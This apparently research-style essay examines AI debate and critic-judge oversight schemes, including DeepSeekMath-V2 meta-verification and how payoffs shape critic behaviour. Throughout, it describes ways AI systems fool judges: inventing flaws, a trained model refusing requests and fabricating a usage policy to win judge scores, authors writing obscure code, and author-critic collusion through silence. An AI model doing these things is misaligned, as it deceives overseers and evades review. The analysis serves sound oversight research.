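Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, and chance could explain the accuracy changes in the other three. But consultancy is sometimes a weak baseline. On mathematics, all three judges did worse with it than with the solution alone, because a lone adviser who keeps defending an answer leads the judge to agree wrongly. The gpt-oss critic only reversed this decline. In the other four rows where debate won, judges also did better with the critic than with the solution alone, by 5 to 19 points of macro-F1.

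Elasky and colleagues offer two conditions that a critic must meet to help, one of which is that it must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. On programming, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so the judges had little to gain from their critiques. A critic can solve more problems than the judge without meeting this condition.

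The judge also has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The team reviewed a sample of rulings for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. In debates, the judges in the three pairings that gained in the original experiments did so in 91% to 100% of the rulings reviewed. Adding a critic made the weaker judges check less. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of rulings without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

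Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained and neither held in the other two, so the data cannot show which matters more. Because there were only five pairings, the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis.

### What happens when the critic is wrong

The June update also compares rulings according to whether the critic was right. The figures are recall, roughly the share of cases that the judge classified correctly:

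| Author and critic / judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 90.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 87.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 77.5% | 52.2% |

Part of the drop is expected, because the problems that mislead the critic are also harder for the judge. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit of debate comes from judges rubber-stamping a critic that is usually right, even though they had prompted the judges to verify solutions themselves and treat both sides critically.

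The judge in the larger Qwen pairing checked the work in 98% of the debate rulings reviewed, which seems to conflict with this. But the team calculated the checking rates only from correct rulings, so they leave out the rulings in which the judge followed a mistaken critic. A judge would also be counted as checking if it wrote out a derivation that merely led to the critic's conclusion.

These critics were free to agree with the author and had not been trained to win. They erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions and seldom invented flaws. The experiment therefore shows judges trusting a mistaken critic, but it is weaker evidence of how they would treat a dishonest one. The trained critics in the DeepMind and Qwen experiments made the opposite error of objecting to correct solutions, and a judge that relied on such a critic would wrongly reject those solutions.

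### The dispute over macro-F1

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to the metric in a comment under the post. Macro-F1 gives a higher score to a judge that accepts and rejects in balanced numbers, even if the judge is only guessing. If half the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random, the one that accepts 50% of them scores 0.50 and the one that accepts 90% scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more agreeable, so debate might look better only because it makes them less agreeable.

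Elasky and colleagues replied that accuracy has the opposite fault when most solutions are correct. On the Opus puzzles, a judge that accepted everything would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378. They then calculated how much of the gain on programming could come from the judge's acceptance rates alone. With the larger Qwen models, the judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so the rates alone could account for about one point of the measured 14-point gain.

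They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of correct solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong solutions it accepts. A judge that guesses at random scores zero, however often it accepts. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, 2026) argues that J is the right basis for choosing between AI judges. It also shows that judges are ranked identically by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on correct and on wrong solutions. Debate's advantage in J was statistically significant in all five rows where the team had reported a gain.

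The reply answers the objection about the direction of the effect, since ordinary accuracy rises in the same five rows. The size of the effect still depends on the measure. For the larger Qwen models on mathematics, the gain is 15.5 points in macro-F1, 6.3 in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in accuracy. The researcher also objected that a critic free to agree is more like the grader's assistant than an adversary. Elasky and colleagues agreed and plan to test adversarial versions under training.

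### Flaws caught and flaws invented

A judge that relies on a critic needs some assurance that the flaws the critic reports are real. OpenAI had this problem in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. Elasky and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that such critiques help people find bugs, but that the critic can also report bugs that don't exist. A critic that also reports flaws it is less sure of will catch more real ones but raise more false alarms.

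Suppose a program contains ten bugs. A cautious critic reports five flaws, all of them real. A bolder critic reports twenty, of which nine are real and eleven are invented. The bolder critic is more useful if the judge has time to check all twenty, but does more harm if the judge accepts every report without checking.

Second-level review, a separate check on whether each alleged flaw exists, can improve this trade-off. Suppose a checker confirms 90% of real flaws and 10% of invented ones. The bolder critic's list then shrinks to about eight real flaws and one invented one, which is better than the cautious critic's five. This works only while the critic has not learned to mislead the checker. If the checker confirms 60% of the invented flaws instead, nearly seven of them stay on the list.

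Since CriticGPT, researchers have tried several ways to keep critics from gaining by inventing flaws. In *RLAC*, the critic earns its reward only when an outside program confirms the failure it reports. No such program exists for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, so the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an AI model to do the checking.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 scores an alleged flaw

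*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes and checks proofs. Its verifier acts as both critic and judge. It lists the flaws it finds in a proof and grades the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed.

The team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. It then trained the verifier to match those grades. The reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* was the mathematicians' grade and *s′* was the verifier's, provided the verifier's response followed the required format.

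This reward doesn't depend on which flaws the verifier lists. For example, a proof might deserve 0 because its seventh step assumes what it is supposed to prove. A verifier that grades it 0 gets the full reward whether it objects to that step or misses the circularity and invents an error in the third step. The verifier could therefore learn to guess from a proof's general appearance that it is bad, and then make up a reason.

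When a proof is sound, the DeepSeek verifier already loses reward for inventing a flaw, because doing so lowers a grade that should have been 1. This is a better incentive than that of a debate critic, whose reward depends on the judge's votes. But when a proof is flawed, the verifier can invent a flaw and still give the right grade, which leaves the author trying to repair a step that was correct.

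To close it, the team added second-level review, which it calls meta-verification:

1. Mathematicians read the verifier's reports and scored them 0, 0.5 or 1. They considered whether the alleged flaws existed and whether those flaws justified the grade.
2. The team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these scores.
3. It resumed training the verifier and multiplied the old reward by the meta-verifier's score.

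In the example, both verifiers still earn 1 for the grade. The one that found the circular step keeps its reward if the meta-verifier gives its report 1. The one that invented an error gets 0 for its report, so its reward is 1 × 0 = 0. If the team had averaged the two scores instead of multiplying them, the second verifier would have kept half the reward for a fabricated report.

On proofs held back from training, the reports' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that assigned these scores had also supplied the reward, so a verifier that had learned to write convincing false reports would show the same improvement. Scores from mathematicians who had no part in the training would be stronger evidence.

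Shao and colleagues then used the checker to replace most of the human grading. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent reports. If a report alleged a flaw, the system ran several second-level checks and counted the report as valid if a majority confirmed it. If enough valid reports agreed on the lowest grade that any report had given, the proof received that grade. If the checks confirmed no flaw in any report, the proof received a 1. The system discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

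In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely, and its grades agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks. The team argues that it works because checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one. That is true when the verifier points to a specific step, but if it alleges a subtle gap somewhere in the proof, the checker has to search the whole proof too.

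Human experts graded the best final proofs. They judged five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to be completely solved and awarded 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 of the system's own checks. This is good evidence that the system seldom accepts a flawed proof. It is weaker evidence about invented flaws, because the experts graded the proofs, not the objections to them.

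### Who checks the checker

A third model could check the meta-verifier, but that model would then need checking too. Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five checkers wrongly confirms an invented flaw 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will confirm it less than 1% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will confirm it 10% of the time, just as a single checker would.

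Shared blind spots are likely in current systems. In the final DeepSeek experiments, one model wrote the proofs, verified them, and had also learned to do second-level review. In the original experiments by Elasky and colleagues, every critic was paired with a judge from the same developer. A reader of their post pointed this out and suggested that related models might understand each other better but might also miss the same errors. The researchers thought the second effect was more likely and planned to test models from different families.

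Giving copies of a model different roles does not make their errors independent. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat that decide together whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. One copy, the sceptic, looks for contradictions, another defends the claim, and the third checks that the evidence covers every part of it. All three read the same material, and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. The sceptic has a veto, but the rule checks for a majority first, so the sceptic's objection has no effect if the other two accept an unsupported claim.

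The same trick can fool judges from different developers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to score well with a judge built on Qwen3-4B, and used the much larger gpt-oss-120b as an independent standard. The Llama model earned very high scores from the larger judge by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and adding an assessment that declared the refusal appropriate. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a public benchmark, and the small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on that benchmark's creative writing tasks.

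The judges were not fully independent, because the small one had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI. The result still matters for second-level review, because a judge that accepts an invented usage policy makes the same mistake as one that accepts an invented flaw. Both accept a specific statement without looking for its source. A developer who measured success by the larger judge's approval would have seen only improvement.

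Kenton and colleagues observe that convincing a judge of the truth seems harder to learn than exploiting its blind spots. They also warn that their judge and author had similar designs and training data, so a person supervising a far more capable system may make different kinds of mistakes.

Replacing the checker with a person breaks the link between models but introduces human errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight. One safeguard is to test any checker, human or AI, on objections already known to be true or false. The true objections could come from collections such as *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which mark the errors in flawed reasoning. False objections are also needed, because otherwise a checker that confirms everything would get a perfect score. The tester would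 invent these objections to sound work and count how many the checker confirms.

Another safeguard is to require evidence that a simple program can test. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) uses an AI checker to review the criticisms that human referees make of research papers. To reject a criticism as refuted, the checker must provide an exact quotation of at least eight words. A program searches for the quotation and downgrades the verdict if it is missing. To call a criticism valid, the checker must list at least three terms it searched for. It can also answer that the paper's text cannot settle the matter, or that it could not tell.

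The program confirms only that the quotation exists, so the checker can still misread what it quotes. The checker also reads the final version of each paper, which the researchers acknowledge can inflate the number of refuted criticisms. Presumably some authors had by then added what the referee found missing.

This method works well when a critic objects that something is missing. If a critic says that the bank program never locks an account, the checker can quote the line that does. But no line it could quote would refute the claim that one of 138 billion orderings loses money, so it should answer that it could not tell. DeepSeek's labelling rule instead gives full marks when the checks confirm none of the alleged flaws, so it would grade the program with the missing lock as correct if the checkers could not confirm the second critic's suspicion.

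## Payoffs that make a false objection a losing bet

A second check on each objection catches some of the false ones, but a critic has no reason to stop making them if it loses nothing when caught. The heavy penalty that the Qwen researchers suggested would give it a reason. The size of the penalty needed depends on how often the judge rules correctly, and for some judges no penalty works. The calculations below assume that the judge upholds or overrules every objection, because undecided rulings raise the question of who wins a tie.

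### Why constant-sum payoffs don't deter a bluff

Suppose the critic receives 1 if the judge rejects the work and 0 if the judge accepts it, and the author receives the opposite. The bank program is correct. If the critic passes, the judge rejects the program by mistake 5% of the time. If the critic alleges a timing bug, the judge rejects it 30% of the time. The false objection therefore raises the critic's expected payoff from 0.05 to 0.30, even though the judge usually accepts the program.

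Raising the stakes does not remove the incentive to bluff. If the critic receives *y* for a rejection and *x* for an acceptance, the bluff is worth (0.30 − 0.05) × (*y* − *x*), which is positive whenever *y* is larger than *x*. Making the two equal removes the incentive to bluff, but also the incentive to report a real flaw.

An overruled objection earns the critic as much as a pass, so the critic loses nothing by making a false one. A constant-sum game could separate the two outcomes by transferring some of the critic's reward to the author whenever the judge overrules an objection. But the author would then gain from false objections, and could attract them by writing correct programs that look broken. Penalizing the critic without rewarding the author is safer, though the payoffs are then no longer constant-sum.

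### The objection threshold

Let the critic gain *g* when the judge upholds its objection, lose *L* when the judge overrules it, and receive *a* for passing. If the judge will uphold an objection with probability *p*, objecting is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is more than *a* when

*p* > (*a* + *L*) / (*g* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the objection threshold. With a gain of 1, a loss of 1 and a payoff of 0 for passing, it is 50%. Whether the flaw exists affects the calculation only because a competent judge upholds true objections more often than false ones. The payoffs therefore separate honest critics from bluffing ones only if the threshold lies between the rate at which the judge upholds false objections and the higher rate at which it upholds true ones.

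The table works this out for a judge that upholds 70% of true objections, with *g* = 1 and *a* = 0:

| False objections upheld | Values of *L* that work | *L* tried | Average payoff, true objection | Average payoff, false objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.43 to 2.33 | 1 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| 65% | 1.86 to 2.33 | 2 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| 75% | none | 2.5 | −0.05 | +0.125 |

When the judge upholds 30% of false objections, a loss equal to the gain is enough to deter them. At 65%, the loss must be about twice the gain and can't be much larger or smaller. At 75%, the loss needed to deter false objections (more than 3) is well above the level that silences honest critics. Changing *g* or *a* doesn't help, because they only move the threshold, which would have to be above 75% to deter false objections and below 70% to keep honest critics objecting.

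### Limits set by the judge's errors

So the judge has to uphold true objections more often than false ones. The difference between the two rates is Youden's J, here applied to objections instead of solutions. The two bank critics make identical objections, so J is zero, and no fine can deter the bluffing critic without also deterring the one that has noticed the missing lock.

A small positive J is enough in theory, but it gives a training run only a weak signal. In the 65% case, a false objection loses only 0.05 on average, while the payoff from a single ruling varies between +1 and −2. A critic would have to make about 3,300 false objections before the average loss was two standard errors from zero. In the 30% case, it would need about 21. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't help, because the random variation grows tenfold too.

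The rates also change during training. Bluffs that succeed 30% of the time at the start may succeed 55% of the time later, and a loss of 1 stops deterring them once they succeed more than half the time. An operator could start with *L* = 2, which deters bluffs until they succeed two thirds of the time, but true objections would then earn 0.10 on average instead of 0.40. A better plan is to measure both rates on a sample of work with known flaws and repeat the measurement during training. Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar audit before anyone uses debate to produce rewards, to check that the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers.

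Their transcripts also show that a judge can reject a valid objection. In one programming debate, the author's program printed 4 for an input of zero when the answer should have been 1. The critic identified this case, though it wrote that the program would print 0. The judge replied that the code handled zero separately, which it did not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. A fine for rejected objections would have penalized this critic even though it had found a real bug.

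Errors in the answer key have the same effect as errors by the judge. Elasky and colleagues found problems in 646 of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, a widely used test collection. One task describes a range of dates in which both ends count, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test requires nine. A critic can truthfully object that a correct program will fail the test, and it is rewarded for doing so if its payoff depends on the test result. The team rewrote or removed such tasks partly to stop critics from winning this way.

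### Objecting on a suspicion

Critics often don't know whether a flaw is real. Suppose the critic thinks it is real with probability *q*, and the judge upholds true objections at rate *t* and false ones at rate *f*. The critic's chance of success is then *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*. If *T* is the threshold, objecting pays when

*q* > (*T* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

With *t* = 70%, *f* = 30% and *L* = 1, the critic should object whenever it thinks a flaw is more likely than not. An operator can also choose how likely a flaw must be before the critic objects, then solve for *L*. If a flawed banking program would do great harm, the operator may want to hear about any flaw that the critic thinks is at least 20% likely. The threshold should then be 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 38%, which requires a loss of 0.38/0.62, or about 0.61.

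This kind of tuning requires a judge that can reliably tell true objections from false ones. When the judge upholds 65% of false objections, a loss of 1.9 makes objecting worthwhile for a critic that is only 10% sure it is right, while a loss of 2.3 requires it to be 94% sure. Nobody knows a judge's error rates precisely enough to choose between those two losses.

A fine also doesn't stop a critic that is confidently mistaken. In another debate from Elasky and colleagues, the critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that updates a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the author pointed to the missing line, the critic repeated the same faulty reasoning. It may have been certain of the flaw, in which case almost no fine would have deterred it. Training could still reduce such mistakes, since reinforcement learning discourages whatever loses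 points, whether or not the critic knew it was wrong.

### Demski's scheme: a score after every turn

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed payoffs of this kind for a debate of any length. The game runs as follows:

1. One player opens with a proposal.
2. The players take turns. After each turn the debate may end at random, and it also ends when neither player has anything to add.
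3. After each turn, the judge evaluates the new statement as if nobody will refute it. An apparently decisive refutation earns the speaker 1 point and costs the opponent 2. A concession or an unconvincing statement earns nothing.

In Demski's example, someone who has found a $100 bill asks what to do with it. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other replies that the person may have to move to a building that doesn't allow pets, and that it would be better to bring donuts to work until the money runs out. The judge finds this convincing, so the kitten's advocate loses 2 points and its opponent gains 1. The kitten's advocate then answers that a friend named Sally would take the animal, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The judge agrees, so the donut advocate loses 2 points and the kitten's advocate gains 1. The donut advocate then concedes, and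 both players finish on −1. If the donut advocate had conceded at once, it would have finished on 0.

The scheme assumes that every bad argument has a refutation the judge will recognise. If so, a player that raises a false objection against an honest opponent gains 1 point and then loses 2 on the next turn. Because the score accumulates, a player that has already lied has no reason to keep lying, whereas it would have one if the judge gave a single verdict at the end.

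The critic earns 1 point when the judge first believes its objection, and keeps that point even if the author later refutes the objection. With a penalty of 2, a refuted objection therefore scores 1 − 2 = −1, while one that survives scores 1. In the terms used above, *L* is 1 rather than 2, and the threshold is 50%.

A penalty of 1 would be too small because the debate can end before the opponent replies. Suppose it ends after each turn with probability *e*. A liar gains 1 point immediately and incurs the penalty only if the debate continues, so with a penalty of 1 the liar's average gain is 1 − (1 − *e*) = *e*, which is always positive. If *e* is 10%, the liar gains 0.1 points on average with a penalty of 1 and loses 0.8 with a penalty of 2. The penalty has to exceed 1/(1 − *e*) to make lying a losing bet, so even 2 is too small if the chance of the debate ending before the opponent can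 reply is more than half.

### Shah's criticism and Demski's concession

Demski recognised that honest play might be only one of several equilibria, which are sets of strategies in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If a player can always find some reply that fools the judge at first, honest and dishonest arguments are equally open to attack. The game then resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain a little by making the other lose more. A player unsure of its opponent should concede as early as possible to avoid repeatedly losing 2 points.

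Honest players also concede early, because they have no sound objection to a good answer. An observer therefore can't tell from a quick concession which equilibrium the players have reached. Short debates also provide little training in refuting false objections.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pressed this point in the comments. Suppose the author opens with a false claim and the critic sees the flaw. The critic earns 1 point for an honest refutation but then loses 2 if the author makes a false reply. If the author is likely to find such a reply, the critic will concede and the false claim will stand. Demski agreed that this was "really bad" and that the chance of a successful false reply would have to stay below 50% in every case.

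Shah also argued that Demski's payoffs were unnecessary. If every argument has a convincing reply, nothing in the game lets the players tell honesty from dishonesty, so no scoring based on the judge can make honesty the only equilibrium. If honest arguments eventually reach a point where no false reply convinces the judge, the honest player gets the last word and wins under ordinary zero-sum scoring. Demski then added a note conceding that the essay offered little argument for preferring non-zero-sum payoffs, but still hoped that false replies, even if they always exist, would be harder to find in training than true ones.

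Shah's defence of zero-sum scoring holds for the author but not for the critic. In the equilibrium Shah describes for debates with alternating turns, the author answers honestly and the critic does whatever gives it a chance of winning. Shah thinks people could still use the author, which is close to the DeepMind team's comparison of the critic to a defence attorney. Demski pointed out that a critic facing a correct answer in such a game loses nothing by lying, and gains if the author ever fails to refute the lie. When the review exists to produce a verdict, those lies cause false rejections, so there is still a case for penalising refuted objections.

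### Mixed payoffs that depend on agreement

Elasky and Nakasako have outlined a scheme for future training that keeps the rivalry only where the two sides disagree. If the critic objects, one side gains and the other pays. If the critic agrees with the author, neither receives anything, except that both pay if the work is wrong. They gave no amounts, but with stakes of one point the payoffs would be:

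| | Work correct | Work flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic agrees | Author 0, critic 0 | Author −1, critic −1 |
| Critic objects | Author +1, critic −1 | Author −1, critic +1 |

Without an answer key, the judge's ruling decides which column applies. If the judge would reject the work 20% of the time even when the critic agrees with it, passing is worth −0.2 on average, so the threshold is (−0.2 + 1)/2 = 40%.

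Elasky and colleagues' programming debates used a more generous rule. Both players can win if the solution is correct and the critic agrees, and the critic loses if it objects to a solution the judge finds correct. If a win were worth one point, passing would be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the same example, and the threshold would rise to 80%. This would discourage bluffing much more, but the author and critic would both earn a point whenever they agreed on flawed work and the judge missed the flaw. These rules were also only part of a prompt, with no reward attached, and the DeepMind runs showed that such a prompt has little effect when a reward favors the opposite behavior.

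Giving no reward for agreement removes that shared bonus, and the joint penalty is meant to discourage shared mistakes. But the penalty applies only if the judge notices a flaw that neither side has pointed out. In their February experiments, Elasky and Nakasako let judges declare both sides wrong. On programming tasks where two GPT-5-mini authors had both submitted wrong solutions, the GPT-5-nano judge ruled correctly 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time when the authors defended their solutions without debating. If judges caught only 11% of shared errors in training, a critic that stayed silent about a known flaw would lose 0.11 points on average instead of a full point. The 11% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers later traced much of it to ambiguous tasks and faulty tests.

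The mixed scheme also rewards the author for drawing false objections. A correct solution earns the author nothing if the critic agrees and a full point if the critic objects and loses. An author in training could therefore learn to write correct work that looks suspicious, as it could if it received the critic's fines.

### Critics that always pass and flaws that stay hidden

Any payoff that discourages objections can also discourage the search for flaws. Suppose 10% of programs are flawed, the judge upholds 70% of true objections, and both *g* and *L* are 1. A critic that reads every program and finds every flaw earns 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per program. A critic that passes without reading earns 0, so careful reading is worthwhile only if the effort lowers the critic's payoff by less than 0.04. Rewarding passes reduces the advantage of reading. With *a* = 0.5 and no fine, the threshold is still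 50%, but the careful critic averages 0.52 and the idle one 0.50, a difference of only 0.02.

An AI critic may reach the same result in a different way. At the start of training it is bad at finding flaws, and perhaps only 30% of its objections are true. If the judge also upholds 30% of false objections, it will uphold 42% of this critic's objections, and the average objection will lose 0.16. Training would then teach the critic to pass before it had learned to find flaws. Operators can counter this by planting known flaws that an idle critic will miss. The risk matters because the spread of AI coding systems quickly produces more code than people can check thoroughly, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. If the automated reviewer always passes, much of that code gets no real review.

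Where correct answers are available, the reward for passing can depend on whether passing was right. *ReCrit* (2026) trains a model to reconsider an initial answer, with a reward of 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one. The penalty is 1.0 for making a right answer wrong and 0.1 for leaving a wrong one. If every attempt to fix a wrong answer succeeds, changing the answer has the higher expected reward when the model thinks the answer is at least 59% likely to be wrong. But if 90% of the initial answers are right, a model that never changes anything still averages 0.53 out of a possible 0.64. Raising the penalty for leaving an error would widen that gap but also lead to more unnecessary changes.

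A fine most discourages reports of flaws that are real but hard to demonstrate. Suppose true objections succeed 70% of the time on average, but half come with a failing test and succeed 95% of the time, while the other half point to subtle problems and succeed 45% of the time. With *L* = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the critic reports none of the subtle flaws, even when it is certain of them. A smaller loss, such as 0.6, would lower the threshold to 37.5% and make those reports worthwhile. It would still deter bluffs that succeed 30% of the time, but not those that succeed 40% of the time. The missing lock that the bank critic suspects is one of these subtle flaws, and a fine based on the average would keep the critic from reporting it.

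How large the fine should be also depends on which mistake the critic tends to make. The following percentages come from the counts that Elasky and colleagues published for their untrained critics:

| Author and critic | Task | Correct solutions the critic objected to | Flawed solutions the critic endorsed | Objections that were false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 1% | 22% | 3% |
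| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 3% | 51% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 5% | 27% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 4% | 53% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 16% | 37% | 33% |

These critics mainly err by endorsing flawed work, and a heavy penalty for false objections would make that worse. Such a penalty suits critics like the trained ones in the Qwen and DeepMind experiments, which had almost stopped conceding.

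Even a low rate of false objections may be too high if the objections serve directly as training penalties. *RLVP* (2026) trained a small model on customer-service tasks and penalized it for breaking procedural rules. The model ended with 0.38 violations per task when a fixed program detected them, but it stayed at about 0.94 and completed none of its tasks when its own critic detected them. The critic missed no violations, but about 6% of its flags were false, and freezing it during training made no difference. The fixed program's results varied widely over only three runs, and no judge checked the critic's flags before they became penalties. Still, all three programming critics in the table raise false objections at more than twice that 6% rate, so the judge would have to filter out most of them before they penalized the author.

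### When author and critic both gain from silence

Constant-sum payoffs protect against collusion between author and critic, but fines and payments for passing remove that protection. Vojtech Kovarik, in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, argues that the zero-sum assumption is critical and that well-meant changes, such as penalising both sides for a draw, may break debate. Any departure from zero-sum payoffs can force a debater to choose between exposing the opponent's flaws and protecting their combined reward.

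Suppose the author receives 1 if the judge accepts its work and −1 if the judge rejects it, while the critic has *g* = *L* = 1 and *a* = 0. The work is flawed, the judge will accept it unless the critic objects, and the judge upholds true objections 70% of the time. If the critic objects, it gains 0.4 on average and the author loses 0.4. If it passes, it gets 0 and the author gets 1. The critic therefore does better by objecting in a single case. But if two models meet repeatedly and take turns as author and critic, each averages 0.5 per case when both always pass, compared with 0 when both always object. They can settle into always passing without exchanging secret messages, as long as training rewards them over many cases and lets each respond to the other's past behavior.

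In reinforcement learning that scores each case separately, a critic gets no credit for favours returned later. It can still score better in a single case by staying silent about a flaw that is hard to demonstrate. If the judge upholds only 45% of objections to such flaws, the critic loses 0.1 on average by objecting and nothing by passing. The author also does better when the critic passes, so neither has a reason to change its behaviour.

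Giving up constant-sum payoffs also sacrifices the existing mathematical guarantees. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines debate as a zero-sum game and counts a protocol as successful only if the author answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. A scheme like Demski's, which has one honest equilibrium among several, would fail that test.

Some researchers go further and give both sides the same goal. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) defines the payoff for each statement as the information it adds about the correct answer. The proposal responds to competitive debates in which dishonest debaters misrepresented the task and used an overconfident tone to mislead the judge. But measuring that information requires knowing the correct answer. In practice, debaters are told to cooperate and check their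 own claims, and a program verifies their quotations. If training instead rewarded both sides for winning the judge's approval, the critic would gain from helping the author mislead the judge.

Neither the Qwen nor the DeepMind experiment can show how readily a trained author and critic would stop raising objections, because in both the critic gained only when the author lost. Until someone tests this, the safest arrangement is probably a critic that never serves as author and whose reward doesn't depend on the author's success. That removes the incentive to trade favours, but the critic will still not report a real flaw if it expects the judge to overrule it.

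## Who wins when the judge cannot decide

If the judge cannot tell whether two transfers in the bank program can collide, it has no good reason to uphold or overrule the critic's objection, so it leaves the matter undecided. This counts as a tie, and the rules of the review must set its payoff. If that payoff is high for the critic, the critic only has to leave the judge unsure, without convincing it of anything.

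### What a vague objection earns

Take the correct version of the program. The critic writes that the handling of simultaneous transfers looks unsafe, without saying which lines or which transfers it means. The judge upholds this objection 5% of the time, overrules it 20% of the time and cannot decide in the other 75%. With constant-sum payoffs and 1 point for a win, the critic's expected share is:

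- 0.80 if ties go to the critic (0.05 + 0.75)
- 0.425 if the two sides split them (0.05 + 0.375)
- 0.05 if ties go to the author

The judge believes the critic one time in twenty under all three rules. Everything else the critic earns comes from confusion.

A critic could also tell a lie that the judge can check, such as inventing a line of code that overwrites an account balance. The judge might uphold this objection 15% of the time, leave it undecided 5% of the time and overrule it 80% of the time. If a tie gives the critic a share *s* of a win, the vague objection is worth 0.05 + 0.75*s* and the invented line is worth 0.15 + 0.05*s*. The vague objection is therefore worth more whenever *s* is above one seventh. Splitting ties evenly sets *s* to one half, which favors the vague objection.

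When ties go to the author, the critic still has a reason to lie, because the invented line scores 0.15 and passing scores nothing if the judge then accepts the program. The rule only shifts the critic from vague claims to specific false ones, which are easier to catch in a second-level review.

A game can split the point in a tie even if the judge isn't allowed to declare one. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to name a winner every time, but the reward was the average of eight votes, so an evenly torn judge gave the critic about half a point. Awarding the whole point to the side with most votes would have removed the 0.125 that the critic gained by turning one vote with a quibble. It would also have given the author less to learn from, because a solution that won five votes would have scored the same as one that won all eight.

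### The same rules when the flaw is real

In the other version of the program, the lock is missing. The critic explains as well as it can which transfers might collide, but it cannot produce a failure. The judge upholds the objection 30% of the time, cannot decide 60% of the time and overrules it 10% of the time. The table shows how often each tie rule leads to the wrong outcome for the two programs:

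| Ties go to | Correct program rejected | Flawed program accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The critic | 80% | 10% |
| Either side, by coin toss | 42.5% | 40% |
| The author | 5% | 70% |

Giving ties to the author almost eliminates false rejections, but it lets through the program with the missing lock 70% of the time. It also rewards the author for confusing the judge, just as giving ties to the critic would reward the critic for doing so. If the judge would uphold the objection 80% of the time with tidier code, writing code that is hard to follow raises the flawed program's chance of acceptance from 20% to 70%.

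An operator can weaken this incentive by setting the critic's reward separately from the decision about the program. Suppose the critic gains 1 when the judge upholds its objection, loses 1 when the judge overrules it, and gets 0 for passing. If an undecided ruling earns the critic *u*, the vague objection to the correct program is worth −0.15 + 0.75*u* on average, and the objection to the missing lock is worth 0.20 + 0.60*u*. The vague objection is worse than passing if *u* is below 0.20, and the objection to the missing lock is better than passing if *u* is above −0.33. Setting *u* to 0 therefore deters the vague objection and still rewards the sound one, and the operator can still hold the program back. As with fines, this works only if the judge reacts differently to the two objections.

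### Choosing the default verdict

Whatever payoff the critic receives, the operator still has to release the program or hold it back. The default verdict is the one that applies when the judge cannot decide. The operator can work it out by comparing the harm of wrongly releasing the program with the harm of wrongly holding it back.

Let *P* be the probability that the work is correct, given that the judge could not decide. Let *A* be the cost of false acceptance and *R* the cost of false rejection. Accepting the work costs (1 − *P*)*A* on average, and rejecting it costs *PR*. Accepting is cheaper when

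*P* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

In a coding style check, accepting a badly named variable might cost $10 in later confusion, while holding up a release for no reason might cost $90. The threshold is 10%, so the operator should accept anything more than 10% likely to be correct. In a safety check on the bank program, accepting a flawed version might cost $990,000, and delaying a sound one $10,000, so the threshold is 99%. An undecided program that is 92% likely to be correct should therefore pass the style check and fail the safety check. Legal burdens of proof reflect a similar weighing of errors.

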